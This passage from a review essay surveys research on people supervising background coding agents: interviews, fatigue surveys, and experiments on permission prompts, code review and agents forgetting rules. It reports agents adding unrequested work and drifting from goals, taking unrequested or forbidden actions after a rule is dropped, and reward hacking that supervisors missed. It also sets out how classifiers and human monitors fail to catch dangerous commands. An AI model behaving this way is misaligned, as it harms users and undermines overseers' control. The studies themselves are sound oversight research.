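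In a random sample of 30 threads, the researchers marked 1,114 passages. Of these, 366 were about review, 230 about updating assets, 204 about planning, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. The low count for monitoring fits with Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that their interviewees rarely watched their agents in real time, although people don't necessarily spend the most time on what they write about most.

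The developers complained that agents departed from their intent by changing the criteria during a run or adding work nobody had requested. One developer counted any addition to the plan as a problem, even if it looked reasonable. Correcting an agent repeatedly could make things worse, because over a long session it built on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce standards that working code can still fail to meet, such as having no duplicate or dead code, and they struggled to keep understanding a code base they had mostly not written.

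Many of these developers responded by putting more effort into the plan. They listed things the agent must not do and named the files it could change. One recommended a one-line definition of "done": a particular test passes and nothing outside a particular file changes. Another had one model write the plan and a second criticise it until the two agreed. Some supplied pseudocode, an informal outline of the program, which limited what the agent could build and ensured that the developer knew the design.

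Some of these developers said that, with a good enough plan, agents ran for days without interruption or finished in a single pass. In terms of the fan-out formula, they accepted a longer contact at the start in return for a much longer neglect time. The trade may well be worthwhile, but these reports of success come from people who had chosen the method. Park and colleagues leave the question of whether more planning reduces later correction to future studies.

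Developers also handed much of the checking to other agents, especially in review. One had models from different companies audit each other's work because each had its own "biases and blindspots". Another ran separate reviews for security and data loss, gaps in the tests, and overengineering, because a reviewer asked to cover everything had given generic advice. Both wanted each check to catch faults that the others missed, but neither reported how many more faults this caught.

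Some checks ran through hooks, scripts that start automatically at a set point in the agent's work. One developer's hook ran the most relevant test after every edit and returned any failure immediately, before the agent could make more edits on top of a broken one. Without the hook, the developer would have learned of the failure much later, in review. Another developer trusted hooks more than written rules because a hook runs every time, while an agent may give a rule less weight as its context fills up.

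Most of the arrangements that Park and colleagues describe still involved people in some way. One developer built a relay that carried messages between two agents but froze and raised an alert if anything odd happened. Others reviewed changes themselves after several rounds of review by agents, since people and agents catch different kinds of error. One developer occasionally rewrote a risky function without an agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Bainbridge had recommended a similar practice for plant operators.

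When developers noticed they were repeating an instruction, they tried to make it permanent. One who was tired of writing the same review comments built a linter that caught the problem before the code was committed. Another kept a file of the agent's mistakes and gave the agent a standing instruction to add to it. A third revised such files after every milestone and reported "compounding effects" that prevented the same kinds of mistake. Optimists about the outer loop expect this, though the account includes no count of how often old mistakes returned. Some files were for the developers themselves, such as an end-of-session note on what was under way and what came next.

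### Fourteen people with several sessions open

Long and colleagues asked specifically about running agents in parallel. In June 2026 they interviewed 14 people for an hour each and invited them to show a real project on their screens. All 14 worked in the same company's research organisation and had answered a message on an internal mailing list that asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions at once. Seven were doctoral students on research internships.

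On average, these people estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time with parallel sessions, 48.6% with a single session, and 6.1% without AI. Everyone in the sample had already adopted parallel work, so the 45.3% cannot be generalized to all developers. Estimates also varied within the group, with three people putting their share of parallel work at 80% to 100%.

Most of the interviewees ran two to four sessions at a time, most commonly three. The most that each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described sending small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. The usual three sessions are half the fan-out of six that the formula gave for 20-minute runs. But the researchers didn't measure how long the agents ran alone or how long each contact took, so it is unclear whether these developers had reached their limit or preferred to stay below it.

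Developers usually opened another session because they were waiting for the first one. One interviewee recalled a well-known comic about programmers who slack off while their code compiles. With five or six agents running, that developer was now "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One said that working on a different feature in each session meant the brain was "fried quickly" after a while. Another found running three sessions a little more tiring, compared it to being a quarterback, and missed alerts when absorbed in one session. Long and colleagues grouped the participants' coping strategies into five practices, and later built a dashboard around those practices for an experiment.

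Planning means choosing which tasks can run at the same time and preparing what each agent needs to know. One developer handed work to agents in a standard packet containing the specification, the project's previous state, the plan and the work already done. Nine of the 14 developers had made reusable files or skills (packaged instructions for recurring tasks) for this purpose.

Isolating means keeping sessions from interfering with each other. One developer used a separate branch and worktree (an additional working copy of the project) to keep agents from disturbing each other's changes. Eleven people divided their tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. One interviewee let sessions overlap in the same repository and then spent more time reconciling the differences than doing the jobs one after another would have taken.

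Logging means writing down what would otherwise have to be remembered. One developer kept a file for each task with the plans, attempts, progress and remaining work. Such a file reduces the time needed to recall a session, which Olsen and Goodrich suspected was the biggest limit on fan-out. If the file is accurate, reading it can also replace reading the code. Another interviewee, who caught up by reading such files, said, "I'm not looking at code."

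Observing means keeping the state of every session in view. Two developers stacked their terminal windows and watched the spinner on each tab to see whether the agent was still active. Ten of the 14 developers arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, but the smaller windows made details easy to miss, and people who turned away even briefly often missed updates.

Triaging means deciding which session needs attention now. The interviewees responded to finished runs, questions, errors and unexpected delays. For example, a deployment that should take two or three minutes was worth investigating if it was still running after ten. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but people missed them most consistently, much as the operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study had overlooked waiting drones. Long and colleagues did not measure how often agents went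 unanswered or for how long.

These practices mostly keep work moving, but a busy agent may still be doing the wrong thing. One interviewee, a senior engineering manager, treated agents like junior staff giving daily updates, and asked both whether an agent was making progress and whether its approach was sensible.

### Surveys of fatigue

Larger surveys have covered tiredness, though not specifically among people who supervise background agents. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Most of its authors work at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from excessive use of, interaction with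 or oversight of AI tools, "beyond one's cognitive capacity".

The question covers both using AI and supervising it, so someone worn out by a long chat counts the same as someone worn out by supervising six agents. It also counts people who felt this way once the same as people who feel it every afternoon. Respondents have to identify the cause of their fatigue, which is difficult when their job may be tiring for other reasons.

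The problem seems to extend well beyond programming. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software engineering and development, 16% in IT, and around 9% in management and leadership. In a sample of 1,488, some of these groups are probably small, so differences of a few points mean little.

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, while the example of low oversight is an agent doing administrative tasks. If respondents understood the difference this way, the extra burden comes from reading output closely, and handing over a task entirely might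 reduce it. But Axios also lists people who oversee several agents among those most at risk.

People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but self-reported productivity fell sharply among those who used four or more. This tool count isn't comparable to the three sessions that Long and colleagues' interviewees typically ran, because someone can run eight sessions of a single tool or use four tools one at a time.

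None of these comparisons shows that oversight causes fatigue. Julie Bedard told Axios that her team did the research partly because they saw the problem in people regarded as high performers, who may already have had heavier workloads. Existing differences between the groups could also explain why 34% of people with "brain fry" intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others, and why brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes when they were tired. Their reports are useful as descriptions of how they felt, but nobody compared them with a count of errors.

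Following the same workers over time can tell researchers more than a single questionnaire. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that AI tools could increase employees' workloads, which led to more burnout and blurred the boundary between work and the rest of life. Long and colleagues' interviewees similarly filled their waiting time with more sessions. The Berkeley researchers recommended keeping work with AI tools to a set part of the day, which is close to Danjou's habit of reviewing several agents in one pass. Because the study covered only one firm, it is hard to separate the effect of the tools from whatever else happened there during those months.

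### Seminars and research laboratories

Park and colleagues think their framework may extend to writing, research and design, where goals are often less precise and automated tests cannot show whether the work is good. Review in these fields would depend more on human judgement. Few studies have followed people who supervise agents in these fields.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that invites university seminar speakers by email and fits them into the available dates. Tao Long, who also led the interviews with the 14 developers, helped to build it. Long and colleagues tested it with ten people in a two-day laboratory study and in three real deployments, each lasting a week. The task resembles background work on software because it continues for weeks and depends on replies that arrive at unpredictable times, but an organiser can't take back an email that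 has offended a speaker.

The agent proposes a plan, the organiser approves it, and the agent drafts the emails for the organiser to check. Written policies determine, for example, how long to wait before sending a reminder. In the paper's example, a speaker asks to present by video and no policy covers the request, so the agent stops and asks the organiser. The organiser allows it, and the system adds the answer to its policies so that the organiser won't have to decide again when another speaker asks. Answering the question therefore also updates the assets, which developers often have to remember to do separately.

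Organisers could rehearse with simulated speakers before sending any real email, and a simulated day took only a minute or two. One organiser who then used the system for real invitations said that it had saved a lot of time and that the rehearsal "cannot be skipped". Another could check the state of the invitations without searching through an inbox. The organisers' policies worked for predictable situations, but real speakers behaved in ways that the simulation hadn't included, so the organisers had to keep adjusting the rules and the tone.

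In the laboratory, participants became more comfortable with delegating and relied on the agent more over the two days, but they still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context. Their growing comfort could reflect better policies or less careful checking. All ten participants were frequent users of generative AI, and every test involved scheduling. The praise from the real deployments comes from a handful of organisers using a tool that the researchers had built.

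Long and colleagues cite a more worrying account from scientific research, a six-week deployment by Kitano and colleagues in which three research agents worked at the same time. The users could not manage the "overwhelming information" that the agents produced, so the researchers began sorting the records into categories to make them easier to follow. Three was also the number of agents that the developers in Long and colleagues' interviews most often ran.

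*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi and Singh warn that an agent whose work drifts from the user's goal can alter data, delete files or misallocate resources, and that a small mistake can spread through a workflow because agents act quickly across many systems. The report covers three oversight practices: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. The developers in Park and colleagues' study oversaw their agents in similar ways, by reviewing, monitoring and teaching them.

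In *Human-guided agentic research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a researcher describes having trouble with just a handful of agents doing original research and reports hearing the same from others. The researchers sometimes failed to notice that an agent was reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to test), and they know only about the cases that someone later discovered.

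## Experiments on human supervisors

Experimenters can plant a fault and see who catches it, which interviews can't reveal because people can't count the faults they missed. Researchers ran such tests in 2026 with dangerous commands, everyday errands and finished code. Another experiment measured the effect of helping people run several agents at once.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

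Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved, and Anthropic compared these decisions with those of auto mode's classifier.

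The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier alone blocked 800 commands, and the testers alone refused 6. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

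Adding the testers as a second check on the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, for a total of 943 commands stopped. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused 6 of them. They would have refused about 17 if they had refused these commands as often as the rest. Perhaps the missed commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Someone who saw only the commands that a classifier found doubtful might do better, because they would have few prompts to answer and a reason to read each one, but the experiment did not test this.

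Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the decline in attention that Bainbridge described, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic also does not explain how it chose when to make the swap. Testers who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 before the swap, which would explain part of the drop. The refusal rate was low even early in a session, so session length can explain only some of the approvals.

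Some features of the study may have made refusals rarer than in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files. A person who reads a destructive command in a disposable environment may reasonably let it run, and the published count of approvals does not show who had read or understood the prompt. Other features may have made refusals more common. The testers knew that someone was assessing them, and a planted command unrelated to the surrounding work should stand out more than a harmful one that arises from it.

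These doubts are unlikely to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. If developers refused dangerous commands four times as often on their own projects, they would still stop only 54%. The test did favor the classifier, though, because the planted commands were meant to be plainly dangerous and Anthropic designed the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions. Developers might do relatively better when a command is dangerous only because of something they know, such as that a folder holds the only copy of last year's tickets. A full comparison would also need false alarm rates, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't give these rates for either the classifier or the testers in the study.

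Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures on 7 August 2026 to explain why auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on several of its plans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* repeats the figures without an independent check. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, finds it credible that people stop reading prompts, but notes that the classifier let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

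The comparison is sensible for choosing a default setting, because a default has to suit people as they usually behave. It is weaker evidence about what people could do with better prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, which spares them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a Python script named setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

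Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish people who are tired of prompts from people who can't tell what a command does. The first group needs fewer prompts, and the second needs prompts that describe a command's effects. The company calls the planted commands "clearly dangerous" but does not describe how much experience the testers had with such commands.

### Approving an agent's errands

People refused much more often in an experiment where the prompts described what each action would do. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent for one day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and the other seven went beyond those goals by, for example, adding $12 travel insurance, reading private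 messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included details such as the recipient or the price.

One group approved or denied all 18 actions. In a second group, a model let 8 of the actions run and passed the other 10 to the participant. People in a third group wrote their own rules before the day began for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act.

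| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The 59.6% in the first group is more than four times the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers. Plain wording may explain part of the difference, but the situations also differed greatly in other ways. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unrequested, whereas each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one planted command in a whole session. Yan's participants also finished in about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for a habit to form.

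Some of the approvals may have been sensible. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan scored both as overreach because the task did not include them, so the blocking rates measure how closely people kept the agent to its assignment rather than harm.

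In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so a person approved each one that went ahead. Filtering out eight prompts saved about 20 seconds on average, but there is no sign that it made people stricter with the rest. Almost half of unrequested actions can therefore go through even when an automated check refers every one to a person, because people approve them.

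The third group's rules resemble a development team's standing instructions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. During the day, they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that came back to them. Their "never" rules automatically blocked another 31, but the group still stopped less than either of the others. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to this condition, so assignment was not fully random.

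It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, and the rules group's ratings did not differ reliably from the others', so the ratings did not reflect the difference in approvals.

### Reviewing finished code

The 13.6% refusal rate for planted commands is a poor estimate of the share of faults people catch in a pull request. Someone answering a permission prompt has been interrupted and must judge one step before seeing its outcome. A reviewer has the outcome, can run it, and usually expects to find something to change. Claude Code users already treat these kinds of requests differently. By Anthropic's count, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to review, because a reviewer may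 also see dozens of good results in a row, but the experiment did not include any reviewing.

The classifier's 89% does not apply to finished work, because the classifier checks for dangerous actions, not harmless mistakes such as the 25-ticket export. If people approve fewer commands, the final review matters more. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

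*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how people review finished code. Each of 36 people used a coding agent for six small Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made it fail the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or made the code fail in an unusual case. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it with their own inputs, question the agent and edit the code before handing it over.

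They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so a team would learn very little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Earlier research on productivity found similar misplaced confidence. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's later follow-up suggested that AI did speed developers up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Both studies concerned earlier tools that developers mostly used live, so they offer only historical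 context for the supervision of background agents.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of confidence. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because some people generally rate themselves higher. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

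People who missed a defect had often done some checking. Some ran generic tests that could not have exposed the fault, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. A developer who tests the ticket export with a search that returns ten tickets would learn nothing about the 25-ticket limit. To find it, the developer has to think of a test that would give a different result if the agent had misunderstood.

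Resolving silent defects takes skill as well as effort. The six beginners resolved 17% of theirs, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The groups are small, but the pattern fits the view that people need to understand the work to judge it, and that practice in delegating doesn't teach them to understand it. The participants were 25 years old on average, and each task involved a single function, so the experiment doesn't show how senior developers would handle a large change in a project they know.

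Keyboard activity was a misleading sign of care. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. Eye movements and watch measurements did not reliably distinguish good checking from bad.

Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions fared. Every participant received this feedback, so practice with the tasks could account for some of the gain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in agents' output to find out whether supervisors still catch them. If feedback caused even part of the improvement, telling supervisors which planted errors they missed could also make them better reviewers, provided those errors resemble real ones.

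A visible failure had a shorter effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people. If larger studies confirm the difference, a single correct task may be enough to make people relax.

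### Labels, complexity and explanations

Developers say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human-authored one. If they were still uncertain, 44% said they would block an AI-authored change, while 19% would block a human-authored one.

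Experiments give mixed support for the idea that developers check code better when they know an AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an older experiment, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers who knew that a model had written the code validated and repaired it better. They had to find and repair faults, whereas Singh and colleagues' participants only had to accept or reject a revision, so the label may matter more when people already have to inspect the code closely.

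Of these two factors, complexity is probably the more useful for teams to control. Reviewers of background work usually know that an agent wrote it, so a reminder adds little. But a developer can reduce complexity by asking for the ticket export in one pull request and the page-numbering fix in another. If Singh and colleagues' result for single revisions also applies to whole pull requests, people should accept fewer bad changes when each change is simple.

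Researchers do not yet know which explanations help a reviewer. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) outlines an experiment in which developers will review an agent's changes with the diff alone, or with the original prompt, a short rationale or the full session record added. The researchers plan to measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time taken. This would test Danjou's hope that a good summary lets him judge a result in seconds. A short rationale could save reviewers time but lower the share of defects they find, if they accept the agent's account and stop looking for what it left out.

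### Help with several sessions

Of these experiments, only the ParallelPilot trial had people run several agents at once. Long and colleagues built the tool after their interviews. It suggests which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. The researchers tested it with 16 developers from their own company, most of whom were fairly new to parallel work.

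Each developer spent 20 minutes on one small application with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes on another without it. The researchers varied which condition came first and which application was used with the tool. Each application came with six tickets. Two required changes to the same file, two others had to be done in sequence, and one involved a product decision that the requirements left open. Without ParallelPilot, developers could still open several sessions, make separate working copies and ask the coding assistant for a plan.

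| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

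Throughput rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with 8 without it. The gain in completed tickets may understate the benefit, because people who finished early had no tickets left to work on. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the last two. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed small improvements in control, but any such effect was much smaller than the effect on awareness.

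A blinking card on the dashboard reduces the kind of delay that Cummings and Mitchell found with unnoticed drones, so agents spend less time idle and one person can keep more of them running. It is harder to tell which part of ParallelPilot helped, because developers also watched a short video about planning parallel work before they used it. Six of the eight who had the tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, which suggests that some of the benefit came from better habits.

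Tracking an agent's progress and judging its work require different information. Suppose the dashboard correctly shows that the ticket export is finished. The developer knows to look at that session, but the export may contain 25 tickets or 4,000, and finding out requires opening the file and remembering what the support staff wanted. The dashboard also does not flag an agent that is building the wrong thing without errors or questions. When asked which set-up made output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

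Better tracking may even weaken judgement. Two participants said checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agents were doing. With an automatic overview, people needed to do this less often. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". A third felt drawn to keep moving through the plan and less inclined to inspect the work closely. Bainbridge worried about this kind of loss over months or years, but these developers noticed something similar within 20 minutes. Long and colleagues therefore recommend making it quick to get from each status message to the code and decisions behind it.

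The trial can't show whether judgement suffered. The researchers confirmed that completed tickets corresponded to real changes in the code, but they did not require participants to review those changes, and they did not measure how accurately anyone verified them. This matters because throughput rose. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 results were faulty and the reviewer missed 8 of them. With 63% more throughput, the same working time produces 163 results, of which about 33 are faulty, and the reviewer would have to catch about three quarters of those to still miss only 8. None of the experiments described here had people look for faults in the output of several agents, or varied the number of sessions to see how the catch rate changes.

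## Experiments on long-running agents and automated checks

How much a supervisor has to catch depends on how often agents make mistakes and how many of those mistakes automated checks catch first. Experimenters can measure both without human participants by running the same tasks many times and changing one condition.

### Keeping to written instructions

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in real projects follow standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md. They collected 621 versions of these files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in those repositories. For each instruction that should leave a visible trace in the code, a model wrote a script to test whether a commit followed it. The researchers accepted a script only if it passed enough trial cases and at least one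 independently written script agreed with it.

Agents followed instructions more often than not. They followed some consistently and others almost never, depending on the kind of instruction and the agent. This breakdown is more useful to a team than an average, because an instruction that agents never follow needs rewording or a check to enforce it. The study can't show that the files caused the good behaviour, since an agent may put tests in the tests folder simply because most projects do. It also leaves out actions that commits don't record, such as asking before installing a library.

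McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided the first problem by using an instruction that no agent would follow by accident. Claude Code had to begin every new or changed function with the comment "@tracked", which it never wrote when the instruction was absent. Across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the first. None of these made a detectable difference. The evidence of no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction, and weaker for position and number of files. Trimming a file to the commonly recommended 300 lines may therefore do little to make an agent follow it more reliably.

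The amount of code the agent had already written in the session mattered more. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a compliance rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. After 15 more functions, the odds would be 19 × 0.944¹⁵, or about 8 to 1, which is a rate of 89%. The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it was detectable in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis, but it reappeared in a second code base and with Claude Opus 4.6.

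An agent can do harm if it forgets an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything." *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance and similar work. In each scenario, a user gives an agent a task with a safety rule, turns to other matters, and later asks it to resume the task. Each scenario ran in four versions, which varied whether the harmless conversation in between was short or long and whether the user repeated the rule at the end. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged over five runs.

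| | Completed safely | Completed but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, rule repeated | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short history, rule not repeated | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long history, rule repeated | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long history, rule not repeated | 76.3% | 12.4% |

A long history reduced safe completions only when the user did not repeat the rule. Without the repetition, the rate of safe completions fell by 12.4 percentage points after a long history and rose by 1.0 point after a short one, a difference of 13.4 points. All seven models that Shen and colleagues tested showed a difference in this direction. With a long history and no repetition, the other four models that ran on providers' servers broke the rule in 9% to 10% of runs, and the small model Qwen3.5-4B broke it in 31.1%.

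The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is very little for an agent that works for hours. Agents therefore began to overlook rules long before they reached the limit on how much text they could process at once.

Shen and colleagues also calculate how a small risk builds up. If an agent has a probability of at least ε of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the probability that it has done so at least once after n opportunities is at least

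1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% risk of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 opportunities is 63%. An opportunity is a moment when the rule matters, such as a possible deletion, so an agent that spends all day reading files accumulates little risk. An agent will not necessarily fail eventually, because the total risk can stay well below 100% if the risk shrinks fast enough from one opportunity to the next.

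On longer runs, the rule may disappear. When an agent's history no longer fits into the model's working memory, software replaces much of it with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven families of models with four methods of compaction. It describes agents that reliably refuse a forbidden action while the rule is in view, then take that action after a summary has dropped the rule. When agents pass work to one another, one agent's departure from the goal can also carry over to the next, so *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends monitoring the history that an agent takes over.

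The most promising remedy is to repeat a rule when it becomes relevant. Shen and colleagues built a guard that stores the user's rules, reminds the agent of the applicable ones when a task resumes, and checks each proposed action against them. With the guard, GPT-5.5 completed 94.0% of the tasks safely and never broke the rule. A plain reminder in the prompt did far less, lowering the small model's violations only from 31.1% to 28.0%. The researchers designed both the guard and the test, so the guard may do less well on rules and tasks they didn't have in mind. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an account by developers of one such agent, describes a similar remedy. In its example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit does so for the first few turns and then stops. The developers' software inserts a short reminder when it detects such a lapse.

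Reasoning before each action may help as well. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which small models had to leave locked files alone while announcements changed which files were locked. Agents that acted directly broke the rule increasingly often as the test went on, while agents that reasoned first broke it at a consistently low rate. With Qwen3-8B, the direct agents broke the rule in 12.8% of attempts even on files whose status had never changed, compared with at most 0.4% for agents that reasoned.

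Some long runs collapse suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the agent's memory being full. Even if agents do well on average, someone supervising six sessions still has to notice when one collapses.

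### Asking about missing information

An agent could have asked whether "export tickets" meant the page or all the search results. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues measured how much such questions help. They took 500 real bug reports and feature requests, each with tests that show whether a solution works, and had a model remove much of the detail. Agents using six models from 2024 and 2025 then attempted the tasks with the full description, the shortened one, or the shortened one and a simulated user who had the full text and answered questions.

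Asking the user questions raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% in relative terms, equivalent to going from 30 solved tasks to 52. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. So even with a helpful user available, agents did not recover everything the short descriptions left out.

Agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to, so the researchers made questions compulsory for this comparison. When the choice was left to the agent, most models could not reliably tell a complete description from an incomplete one. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4, with 89% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 84%. Training can improve this. An agent trained with a method called *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask on 84.0% of all instructions.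 The second figure is needed because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first.

The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* replied at once and asking it took up no one's time, whereas a supervisor may be in a meeting and needs time to recall the task. Extra questions don't always justify the interruption. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more. Its researchers trained a model to choose questions that were relevant and that a user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The agent asked all of them before starting work, which suits background sessions because the person who delegated the task is probably still at the keyboard.

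Some settings for unattended work discourage questions. According to Claude Code Docs, auto mode nudges the agent to continue without asking for clarification, although the agent still asks when the prompt explicitly relies on questions. Another mode, meant for locked-down automatic runs, blocks every attempt to ask. These settings guard against what happened in some of McMillan's sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, where the agent replied with a question, nobody was there to answer, and the run ended without any code. For each task, a team has to decide whether an idle agent or a wrong guess would be worse.

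### Tests and fixed rules

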